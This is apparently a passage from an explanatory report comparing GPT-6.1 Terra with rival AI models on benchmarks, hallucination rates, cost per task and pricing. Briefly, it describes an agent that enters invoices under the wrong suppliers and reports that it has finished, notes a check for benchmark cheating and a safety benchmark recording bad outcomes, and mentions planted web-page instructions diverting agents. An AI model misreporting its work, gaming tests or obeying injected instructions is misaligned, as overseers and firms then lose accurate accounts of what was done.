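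With written instructions, Terra used about 126,000 tokens per task, counting both successes and failures. Those tokens would cost about 13 cents if they were all uncached input, though caching would lower the cost and output tokens would raise it. Of the other five models, Gemini used about 180,000 tokens and Doubao 105,000. The video increased Terra's use to about 299,000 tokens when provided during the task and 433,000 when provided beforehand.

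These results have two important limits for a firm that wants to automate office software. Chen and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.6 Terra, Sol, Astra or any Claude model, so their results can't be used to check OpenAI's own comparisons. The test also made clicking easier than it often is in practice. The agent received each screenshot with a list of the page's elements and their identifiers, so it could select a button by its label instead of working out where the button was on the screen. An old accounting program may not provide such a list.

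### How much does a wrong click cost?

All these benchmarks score the result of a task, which is a sensible way to measure ability but leaves out much of the risk. EgoUseBench gives full marks to an agent that puts the wrong product in the cart and later removes it. That rule is fair for a shopping cart but would be wrong for an agent that sent a payment to the wrong supplier and then corrected the supplier's name. Agents' Last Exam scores the files that the agent delivers, so an agent that also deleted something unrelated wouldn't necessarily lose points. These tests also aren't designed to measure whether instructions planted on a web page can divert the agent.

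Two models can have similar ability scores but differ greatly in how safe they are to leave alone with a computer. On its internal safety benchmark of computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI reports a rate of bad outcomes of 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4% for Astra, although the two are less than six points apart on Agents' Last Exam.

Chen and colleagues sorted the failures of four models, including Terra, by type. They found that 90% of the failures on tasks with written instructions came from matching the request to the wrong item on the site. Picking Northern Paper instead of Northgate Paper is the same kind of mistake.

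A benchmark would give the same 94% score to two agents that each handle 9,400 of 10,000 invoices correctly, whatever they do with the other 600. Suppose the first stops and flags its 600 for a clerk, who clears them in 20 hours at two minutes each. The second enters its 600 under the wrong suppliers and reports that it has finished. Someone then has to find those errors among 10,000 entries, perhaps after the firm has paid some of the invoices.

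## Does it code better and get more facts right?

GPT-6.1 Terra is much better at coding than GPT-5.6 Terra and much less likely to state something false. Outside tests support OpenAI's claims on both points. There is little evidence that it also writes better.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0

OpenAI measured Terra's coding on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that an agent does by typing text commands into a computer's terminal. The tasks come from software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media, according to *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, Artificial Analysis' results page for its own runs.

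Merrill, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Bench*, describe the design of an earlier version. Each task has its own computing environment, a solution written by a person and a set of tests. The human solution shows that the task is possible, and the tests decide whether the agent has succeeded. A simple task of this kind might go as follows (the details are illustrative, and the real tasks are harder):

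1. **Setup.** The agent gets a computer containing a program that imports invoices, and a note that some totals are wrong.
2. **Investigation.** The agent lists the files, reads the error log and runs the program on a few old invoices. It finds that the program reads "1.080,00", the German way of writing 1,080, as 1.08.
3. **Repair.** The agent edits the code and runs the program again.
4. **Grading.** The tests run the repaired program on invoices that the agent hasn't seen and compare the totals with the correct ones. A repair that fixes German invoices but breaks American ones fails.

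At max effort, OpenAI reports, GPT-6.1 Terra solved 50.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra 21.5%. The decimals suggest that OpenAI ran each task five times, which would make 166 successes in 330 attempts for the new model and 71 for the old one. Here are those scores beside other models' best results from OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0, as reported by OpenAI |
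|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% |
| **GPT-6.1 Terra** | **50.3%** |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% |

The new Terra beats GPT-5.6 Sol, the former flagship, by 13 points. The old Terra's score looks right because it is close to the 20.8% that Terminal-Bench reported for the same model on version 3.0 in July. The best score on that version was only 34.4%.

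Top scores have risen since then. On 28 November, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra third with 64.1%. Terra scored 50.3% at max effort, so a developer who leaves it at its default setting will probably get less.

### Why did an outside test find a smaller gain?

Artificial Analysis measured a gain of about 20 points from the old Terra to the new one in its own run of the benchmark, while OpenAI's figures imply a gain of 29. Each task is worth about 1.5 points, so the gap is equivalent to about six tasks.

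Chance could account for much of that. An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, a copy of the leaderboard, gives each score a margin of error. The margin is 2.4 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 11.2%. Comparing the gain OpenAI reported with the one Artificial Analysis reported involves four scores. If each has a margin of 3 points, the margin on the comparison is about 6 points (3 × √4). That margin could well be larger here, because scores near 50% usually vary more than scores near 10%.

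Snorkel AI lists each result under both the model and its harness, because the way a harness passes on error messages or manages a long history can change the score.

Limits on time and output can also make a model fail a task it could otherwise complete. Terminal-Bench gave every task in version 4.0 the same eight-hour limit, and leading models now rarely run out of time. Most of the remaining errors come from models that refuse a task or exceed their output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 had trouble with the output limit in a run that used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Terra at max effort also generates a lot of hidden reasoning, so a tester who allows less than its full 128,000 tokens of output might cut it off mid-task.

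Refusals could lower an outside tester's score more than OpenAI's own. Some of the tasks involve security, and a safety filter may stop a model from doing work it is capable of. OpenAI tested Astra either in its research environment or through the API, and warns that the results may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT. If it tested Terra in the research environment, fewer filters may have interfered.

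Artificial Analysis's figure is probably the better guide for customers, because the company generally has to use the same public service they do. A gain of 20 points would still nearly double the old model's score.

### Does the gain carry over to other coding?

Terminal-Bench may exaggerate the progress between OpenAI's last two generations. GPT-6 Astra scored 21 points higher on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the difference was much smaller on two other coding benchmarks that OpenAI ran:

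| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 47.5% | 53.3% | 5.8 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 |

FrontierCode measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the agent's change. They might reject a change that passes every test because the code is too messy to maintain. If Terra improved in the same pattern as the flagships, a company that uses it for routine changes to existing software will notice a smaller difference than you would expect from the Terminal-Bench scores.

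Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 has 70 scientific research tasks, such as analyses and simulations. Experts in the life, physical, earth, mathematical and engineering sciences wrote and reviewed them. The agent again works in a terminal, and each task has its own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4% and Astra 64.6%, an even bigger jump than on the general benchmark.

A good general score doesn't guarantee a good scientific one. Claude Opus 5 was only five points behind Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it scored 30.0% on the science tasks, less than half Astra's score. Terra's general score is close to Opus 5's, so it could plausibly score near either model on science. A laboratory should try Terra on its own analyses before relying on it.

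OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol or Astra for the hardest coding. Even at max effort, Terra failed about half of the Terminal-Bench tasks. But a company with good automated tests can give each job to Terra first, run the tests, and pass only the failures on to Astra.

If both models use the same number of tokens, an attempt costs ten times as much on GPT-6 Astra as on Terra, say $10 instead of $1. Sending 100 jobs straight to Astra then costs $1,000. If Terra tries all 100 first and solves 50, the total is $600, made up of $100 for Terra and $500 for Astra to try the rest, and the company should end up with at least as many solved jobs. This works only if the tests catch bad code. If they miss it, part of the saving comes from accepting Terra's mistakes instead of sending those jobs to Astra.

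### OpenAI's test of factual errors

Automated tests can catch a mistake in code before anyone uses it, but there is no similar check for a false date in a business proposal, so how often the model invents such details matters more there.

OpenAI measures this with an internal set of prompts chosen to induce factual errors, or, as Wheatley puts it, designed to trick models. One such prompt might ask in which year a company won an award that it never won. A good answer corrects the premise, and a bad one supplies a year. OpenAI reports these error rates:

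| Reasoning effort | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.7% | 53.6% |
| Max | 4.3% | about 22% |

GPT-6.1 Terra makes fewer errors at low effort than GPT-5.6 Terra did at max. A firm that ran the old model at a high setting only to avoid false statements could therefore switch, lower the effort, and pay for fewer output tokens. The new model's error rate at max is still only about a quarter of its rate at low.

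Terra at max effort may also be about as accurate here as Astra, the flagship. OpenAI's announcement for Astra lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra had a rate of 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. The comparison holds only if this is the same test used for Terra, which it probably is, though OpenAI doesn't use the same name for both.

These figures don't measure error rates in ordinary use, because people mostly ask models to do things like shorten an email or explain a formula, which offer few chances to invent a fact. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 ordinary prompts are as tricky as the ones in OpenAI's test, and that both Terra models get 0.5% of the other 980 wrong. At low effort, the new Terra would make about 3 errors on the tricky prompts and the old one about 11. Each would make about 5 more on the rest, for overall rates of 0.8% and 1.6%. The new model's error rate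 would be half the old one's, whereas on the test it is less than a third.

The choice of prompts can also favor a newer model. If two equally good models each get a random 5% of questions wrong, and a tester gives the second model only the questions that the first got wrong, the second will get 95% of them right and look far better. OpenAI may not have chosen its prompts this way, but any test built from the failures of older models has this bias to some degree. The same caution applies to the OpenAI addendum's coverage of hallucinations in cases that users flagged, because people flag answers that went wrong.

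### AA-Omniscience: guessing or admitting ignorance

An outside benchmark gives better evidence, because its makers didn't build it around OpenAI's models and they test many companies' models on it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science and engineering, software, and the humanities and social sciences. The model has no web search or other tools. It is told to answer only if it is confident, and that no answer is better than a wrong one.

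One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. A grading model, itself an AI, puts each response into one of four classes:

- **Correct:** "24.8".
- **Partially correct:** "25", which is accurate but not precise enough.
- **Incorrect:** "28.0".
- **Not attempted:** the model says that it isn't certain of the value.

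Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers and asks what the model did with the other questions:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one. A model with high accuracy can still do badly on this measure. In the original tests, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39%, among the highest of any model, but a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had a slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but a much lower hallucination rate, and it came first overall.

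GPT-5.6 Terra was an even more persistent guesser, with a hallucination rate of 88%. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the rate is 38%, while accuracy rose by only 2 points. An example with 100 questions shows how much difference that makes. Suppose the old model knows 40 of the answers and the new one 42, and leave partially correct answers aside:

| Out of 100 questions | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|
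| Correct | 40 | 42 |
| Doesn't know the answer | 60 | 58 |
| Wrong answer | 53 (88% of 60) | 22 (38% of 58) |
| Admits that it doesn't know | 7 | 36 |
| Share of its answers that are correct | 43% | 66% |

The new model gives 31 fewer wrong answers, almost entirely because it guesses less. If it had learned the two extra facts but still guessed 88% of the time, it would have given 51 wrong answers, down from 53. The starting accuracy of 40% is an assumption, but wrong answers fall by about 58% with any figure between 30% and 50%.

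In this example, more than half of the answers the old model gives are wrong, while about two in three of the new model's are correct. The benchmark's overall score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which gives −13 for the old model and +20 for the new one.

A model could get a hallucination rate of zero by refusing to answer anything, so the rate means little unless accuracy is reported too. Terra's accuracy rose, even though a model that guesses less loses some answers it would have guessed correctly.

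GPT-6.1 Terra still guesses far more than the best models. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers the October 2026 version, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. That version dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before, and older results are only roughly comparable.

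The benchmark also differs from normal use in ways that could help or hurt. Few users tell a model that they prefer no answer to a wrong one, and without that instruction Terra may guess more, though a firm can easily add it. But most business users can give Terra web search or their own documents. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models that recognize gaps in their knowledge are especially suited to using tools, because they can identify when to look something up. If Terra is unsure of the tax rate on an invoice from Portugal, it can search for the rate or flag the invoice, while a model that guesses would enter a number.

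### Does it write better?

OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra has "clearer, more natural writing" than GPT-5.6 Terra. This claim is harder to check than claims about coding or factual accuracy, because no script can test whether a paragraph is clear.

The best evidence would be a blind comparison, in which readers pick the better of two texts on the same subject without knowing which model wrote which. Nobody seems to have published one for the old and new Terra. Artificial Analysis does use blind comparisons in GDPval-AA, a benchmark of work from 44 occupations, but those compare whole pieces of work, so a spreadsheet with the right numbers could beat one with a better-written summary.

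Artificial Analysis also has a benchmark for how models communicate, AA-PersonalityBench, which combines judgments on 30 personality traits with 21 measured features of a model's style. It could show that Terra has become warmer or more formal, for example, but readers would still have to decide whether they like the change.

OpenAI published praise from customers when it launched Astra. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, said Astra's reports were clearer and more concise, and the trading firm Jane Street found Astra's messages about coding work easier to follow. But OpenAI selected these comments, and they concern a much more expensive model. The evidence for Terra is mostly OpenAI's own claims.

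A firm can run its own blind comparison in an afternoon. It could give both models the facts for 30 real proposals, remove the model names from the drafts, shuffle each pair and ask the people who normally send proposals to pick the better draft. If the two models were equally good, the new one would win 20 or more of the 30 pairs only about 5% of the time. Someone should check the facts in each draft separately, since a reader judging style can easily miss a wrong delivery date.

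## How does it compare with other models at the same cost?

When GPT-6.1 Terra came out, Artificial Analysis found that its low and medium effort settings were better value than any rival. At higher settings, another model, probably GPT-6.1 Sol, was better value.

### What goes into the Intelligence Index?

Artificial Analysis combines its test results into one number, the Intelligence Index. It puts each result on a scale from 0 to 100 and takes a weighted average. Terra's launch score comes from version 4.3, to which Artificial Analysis gave these weights:

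| Category | Weight | What the tests cover |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 30% | Long business projects (15%), tasks from 44 occupations (10%), workflows across business apps (5%) |
| Coding | 20% | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), scientific programming (10%) |
| General | 30% | AA-Omniscience accuracy (10%) and avoiding hallucination (5%), long PDFs (10%), other long texts (5%) |
| Scientific reasoning | 20% | Very hard academic questions (10%), research-level physics (10%) |

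The workflow test, AutomationBench-AA, has 657 tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. A model's score on each task is the share of objectives it completes, or zero if it breaks a rule. For example, a model that completes four of five objectives scores 80%, but it scores zero if it also emails a customer it was told not to contact.

The index mostly leaves out the work OpenAI built Terra for. It consists mainly of English text, and Artificial Analysis measures visual reasoning separately. Even AutomationBench-AA has the model work through APIs rather than by looking at a screen and clicking.

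### What is the cost-efficiency frontier?

Artificial Analysis also calculates each model's cost per task on the index from the tokens it used, their prices and its typical rate of cached input. A model is on the cost-efficiency frontier if no other model scores at least as high at the same or lower cost. If another model does, and either scores higher or costs less, it dominates the first one.

Here are four models as they stood shortly after GPT-6 Astra's release in September, all but GLM-5.3-Flash at max effort:

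| Model | Intelligence Index v4.3 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38 | $0.18 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | $0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | $1.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 |

GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, has the same score as GPT-5.6 Terra and costs 82% less. Luna is cheaper than GLM-5.3-Flash, and Astra scores higher. Of these four models, only GPT-5.6 Terra is a bad buy, at least for someone who considers only score and cost.

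Each effort setting counts as a separate entry because it has its own score and cost, so a model can be on the frontier at some settings but not others.

### The launch results

At max effort, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 48, which is 6 points above GPT-5.6 Terra, 10 above GPT-6 Luna and 4 below GPT-6.1 Sol. At lower effort settings, it beat GPT-5.6 Terra by 7 to 13 points.

| Model at max effort | Intelligence Index v4.3 | Cost per task |
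|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | $1.40 |
| **GPT-6.1 Terra** | **48** | **$0.40** |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | $0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 | $5.46 |

The new Terra beats the old one by a wide margin. Its cost per task is 71% lower, although the price cuts alone could account for that. Sol scores 4 points higher than Terra for another 32 cents per task, and Astra scores one point higher than Sol for another $2.54.

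Most of the 6-point gain seems to come from two tests. Artificial Analysis found that Terra improved by about 20 points on Terminal-Bench, which has a weight of 10% and so adds 2 points to the index. On the other test, the hallucination rate fell by 50 points, which at a weight of 5% adds 2.5, and a small rise in accuracy adds 0.2. Together these make 4.7 points, so the remaining tests, with 75% of the weight, added only about 1.3. A company that wants Terra for long reports or business analysis shouldn't expect the same improvement in that work.

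### Which model beats Terra at high effort?

Only Terra's low and medium settings were on the frontier at launch. Artificial Analysis doesn't name the model that beats Terra's higher settings, but GPT-6.1 Sol is a likely candidate. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put all of Sol's effort settings on the frontier in September.

Sol at max effort can't be the model that dominates Terra, because it costs more. To dominate Terra at max effort, a rival has to score at least 48 and cost no more than 40 cents. Sol scored about 42 at low effort and 52 at max. If its score rises evenly across its five effort settings, it would score 49 or 50 at xhigh, the setting just below max.

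The cost of that setting is harder to estimate. Claude Opus 5.5 costs about ten times as much per task at max effort as at low. If Sol's cost grows at the same rate, in equal steps, Sol at xhigh would cost about 40 cents per task, the same as Terra at max, and score slightly higher. This is a rough estimate. A cheap open-weight model could also have pushed Terra off the frontier.

The result is less surprising given how many tokens Terra uses. At max effort, the token counts Aleinikov cites work out to $650 of output on Terra and $670 on Sol, so Terra saves almost nothing on output despite charging half as much per token. The rest of the saving presumably comes from cheaper input.

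If Terra at medium effort isn't quite good enough, a developer should therefore try Sol at reduced effort before turning Terra up to max.

### A different 48 for coding

Artificial Analysis also gave Terra 48 on its Coding Agent Index v2.0, against 54 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 31 for GPT-6 Luna. Terra's identical score on the Intelligence Index is a coincidence, since the two indexes use different scales. For the same reason, Luna's 38 on the Intelligence Index doesn't mean that it codes better than its coding score of 31 indicates.

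Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes version 2.0 of the index as the average of Terminal-Bench 4.0, FrontierCode v1.1 and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA. SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA has 124 questions about how existing software works. An agent has to trace the relevant code and explain it, and its answer passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist.

An attempt scores zero if a safety refusal ends it, so a strict filter can lower a model's score here too.

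Version 2.1 replaced version 2.0 in November. It uses a newer version of FrontierCode and checks more strictly for cheating on Terminal-Bench, so Terra's 48 can't be compared with scores on the current leaderboard. Artificial Analysis also warns that the highest-scoring agent isn't necessarily the best for every workflow, because answering questions about code and writing it are different skills.

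More effort doesn't always help, either. On an earlier version of this index, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3 points higher at xhigh than at max.

### Did the new index change the picture?

The day after Terra's launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the Intelligence Index with version 5. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability now count for 25% each, and 60% of the index uses private questions or answers. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable. These are the results at max effort:

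| Model at max effort | Intelligence Index v5 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |
| **GPT-6.1 Terra** | **Top ten, probably 50 or lower** | **$0.96** |

Terra is the cheapest of the ten highest-scoring models, and Claude Fable 5.1, at $13.04 per task, is the most expensive. But Terra at max effort is only 24% cheaper than Sol on the new index, compared with 44% on the old one. By the same rough method, Sol at xhigh would score about 50 for 71 cents, so it is probably still a better choice than Terra at max.

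The exception is coding, where Terra scored 42% on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark of 132 tasks in real open-source projects. That was level with Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 46%, so Sol must have scored lower than Terra. A change gets zero if it fails any essential check and between 70% and 100% if it passes them all, so between 42% and 60% of Terra's changes passed every essential check.

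Terra leads three other models by about 16 points. 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, reports 25.2% for GPT-6 Luna, 25.7% for Gemini 4 Argon and 25.5% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. With three attempts at each task, chance could easily explain a gap of 4 points, but not one this large.

Kimi leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, well ahead of Terra, but Terra beats it on FrontierCode, which is closer to the work of changing existing software. The flagships improved less outside Terminal-Bench, but that seems less likely for Terra given its FrontierCode result.

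### Why were some users disappointed?

Many of the first comments were negative, according to TMTPost's *GPT-6.1 Terra发布，评论区：拉完了* (2026), a Chinese news report that collected reactions from X, Reddit and Hacker News. Users had hoped for a model that could beat Claude Opus 5.5, and one Reddit post called the release practically an advertisement for Claude. Others complained that OpenAI had published too few benchmarks.

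These complaints are mostly about what OpenAI chose to release. Someone who needs the best model available has no use for a cheaper mid-tier one, but it may still process invoices well.

A more serious objection was that Terra has no obvious place in the range. One user pointed out that Terra costs ten times as much as Luna, and argued that people who want the lowest cost should choose Luna and those who want more ability should choose Sol. The results at max effort support this view, but no other model matched Terra's scores at low and medium effort for the same money.

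One person who tried Terra found it worse than GPT-6.1 Sol at operating a computer, and slower than advertised. A single report without details of the tasks or settings is weak evidence against the benchmarks. But this one concerns Terra's main selling point, and nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published a systematic comparison of the two models on computer use.

Ted Sanders, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on Hacker News that Terra may communicate better than Sol and Astra on technical subjects. He said it was faster than them and close to them on vision and computer use, but slightly behind on most other tasks. He acknowledged that it wasn't a major release for subscribers. His description fits the test results well.

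LeMagIT's *OpenAI casse les prix de GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) calls the ratio of price to performance very favorable on paper, but reports that business analysts worry that the number of models confuses buyers and that benchmarks don't reflect how companies use the models.

### Is it still good value in December?

Since Terra's launch, OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2. The gap between Terra and the most capable models is now wider, but that doesn't by itself make Terra worse value. A better model can take Terra off the cost-performance frontier only if it costs no more per task, and the most capable models cost many times as much.

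GPT-6.2 Sol has the same prices per token as GPT-6.1 Sol, so if it scores higher with a similar number of tokens, it offers better value at every setting. Terra at high effort would then be even harder to justify, and Sol at low effort might overtake Terra at medium. A developer who chose Terra in October has good reason to repeat the comparison with the new Sol.

Terra also faces competition from open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on version 5 of the index, and its developer, Moonshot, planned to release the weights by 4 November. A firm that can't send its invoices to an outside company could then run Kimi on its own machines, which it can't do with Terra. The best open-weight models already available for download in late October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both scored 32, well below Kimi, though a low price could still put them on the frontier.

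### Which work is Terra best for?

Terra compares best with other models on computer work. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI reports that Terra scored 60.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.2%, but Terra cost about one-ninth as much per task. On the Intelligence Index, which hardly tests this kind of work, Terra scored 10 points lower than Opus.

Suppose an attempt costs $1 on Terra and $9 on Opus, and the gap in scores means Terra fails 3.2 more jobs in every 100. Terra saves $800 per 100 jobs, so it is cheaper unless each extra failure costs more than $250. A failure will usually cost less than that when the job is filling out forms or logging the shots in a film, but it could cost far more when the job is a contract or a structural drawing.

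Terra also looks like a good choice for routine changes to existing code, given its FrontierCode result. It seems good for looking up facts when a wrong answer is worse than none, because its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is 38%, compared with 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The evidence doesn't favor Terra for difficult science or simple text work. Sol scored 58% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 69% on the hardest research physics questions, close to Astra on both, and it costs only 31 cents more per task than Terra at max effort. For simple text work, such as sorting customer emails by topic, the much cheaper Luna may do well enough.

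## Why did OpenAI cut the price?

OpenAI hasn't explained the cut. Competition probably contributed, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon can't have prompted the cut, because Google announced that model two days after Terra came out. The new price also follows a pattern OpenAI set with its other models in September.

OpenAI's only comment on the cut in its launch announcement is that the lower price makes it "practical for developers to automate high-volume work". That describes a benefit to customers but doesn't explain why OpenAI could afford the cut or why it came in October. In July, OpenAI attributed its GPT-5.6 price cuts to lower running costs. The lack of a similar explanation this time isn't good evidence that costs stayed the same, since a launch announcement is mostly advertising.

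### The old price no longer fit the range

GPT-6 Luna came out in September with an input price 50% lower than GPT-5.6 Luna's and an output price 58% lower. Terra's input and output prices fell by the same percentages in October.

The match comes from a change in the ratio between OpenAI's output and input prices. Output cost six times as much as input on GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, but it costs five times as much on every GPT-6 model. Once OpenAI had decided to halve Terra's input price, the new ratio put the output price at $5.

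GPT-6 Sol's price had also made the old Terra hard to justify. A new Terra had to cost less than Sol and more than Luna, so its input price had to be between 10 cents and $2.

So OpenAI had good reason to cut Terra's price whatever its rivals did in October. But this explains only why the price had to fall below $2, not why OpenAI chose the price it did instead of, say, $1.50. It also doesn't explain why Sol was so cheap in September. The reason could again be competition, lower costs or an attempt to win more customers.

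### Was it a response to Gemini 4 Carbon?

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October as its strongest model, with an emphasis on cybersecurity and long tasks (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Google built it for work such as finding and patching subtle bugs across large codebases (TrustList, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). At first, only selected cyber defenders could use it (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Everyone else had to wait until 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

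These are the main price moves before and after Terra's launch, per million tokens:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Move | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra, general release | $2.50 | $15.00 |
| 30 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra, first cut | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| Probably by early September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, introductory price | $0.75 | $3.75 |
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 |
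| Mid-October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon, introductory price | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| **26 October** | **OpenAI** | **GPT-6.1 Terra** | **$1.00** | **$5.00** |
| 28 October | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, cyber defenders only | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, general release | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, 20% below GPT-6 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| 1 December | Google | Argon and Carbon, end of introductory price | $4.00 | $20.00 |

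OpenAI couldn't have been matching a price that Google hadn't announced, though it may well have expected another strong model from Google, which had teased Gemini 4 in July and released Argon in mid-October. If either company copied the other's prices of $2 and $10, it was Google, because OpenAI's Sol already had those prices when Argon was released.

Carbon is also in a different class. It cost twice as much as Terra per token in November and has cost four times as much since 1 December. Google DeepMind compares Carbon with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and compares a smaller model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, with Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some benchmarks appear in both comparisons:

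| Benchmark, as reported by Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 77.4% | 71.6% | 69.8% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline part | 81.5% | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| Chartography (charts) | 72.5% | 66.6% | 63.2% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 64.8% | 51.4% | 58.3% |
| Vending-Bench 2 (money left after running a simulated business) | $16,484 | $14,549 | $9,107 |

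Carbon beats Terra on all five, but by less than 10 points on each of the first four. A firm that finds Terra's results good enough has little reason to pay four times as much per token for Carbon.

Hydrogen is the closer rival. It beats Terra by 2 to 4 points on the three tests nearest to office work, but trails by 7 points on science. According to Google Cloud's price list, it costs $1.50 and $7.50, 50% more than Terra. Google lists its announcement above Carbon's general release, so it probably came out after 10 November and probably didn't cause Terra's price cut either.

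### Pressure from cheaper models

Google's Flash models are a better candidate. Google's price page for developers listed Gemini 3.7 Flash at 75 cents per million input tokens when it was the company's most capable Flash model. Gemini 3.8 Flash came out at the same price. SiliconANGLE reported that, by Google's account, it beat both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on nine of 16 benchmarks. OpenAI included Gemini 3.8 Flash in its launch comparisons for Astra, so it was probably available by early September.

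GPT-5.6 Terra therefore cost about three times as much per token as a Google model that could compete with OpenAI's flagship of the summer. After the cut, Terra still costs a third more than Gemini 3.8 Flash for fresh input and output, but a third less for cached input. Here are its other main competitors, mostly from the table in Franzen (2026), *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, which dates from two weeks after Terra's launch:

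| Model | Developer | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| **GPT-6.1 Terra** | **OpenAI** | **$1.00** | **$5.00** |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | $0.75 | $3.75 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak hours | DeepSeek | $0.30 | $1.20 |
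| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The Opus price follows from OpenAI's statement that Terra costs a quarter as much per token.

Terra's new price is close to that of GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model. Before the cut, Terra's output cost 2.7 times as much as GLM-5.3's. Open-weight models put pressure on prices because any hosting company can run them and compete for the same customers. DeepSeek's model is still far cheaper than Terra, and its price drops further outside peak hours, to 15 and 60 cents.

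Google seems to have felt the same pressure earlier. When it launched Gemini 3.6 Flash in July, Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) noted that Google was focusing on efficiency and pricing while its competitors, including Chinese open-source developers, were releasing models faster.

Companies also clearly watch each other's prices. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember all cost 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output, at least for shorter prompts. Three companies with different chips and models are unlikely to set the same two prices based on costs alone. This is the best evidence that competition shapes OpenAI's prices, but it concerns the cheapest tier. No other model in the table has Terra's exact price, so OpenAI probably wasn't matching a particular rival when it set that price.

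### Is Terra cheaper to run?

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published Terra's size or the hardware it runs on, so any answer has to rest on inference.

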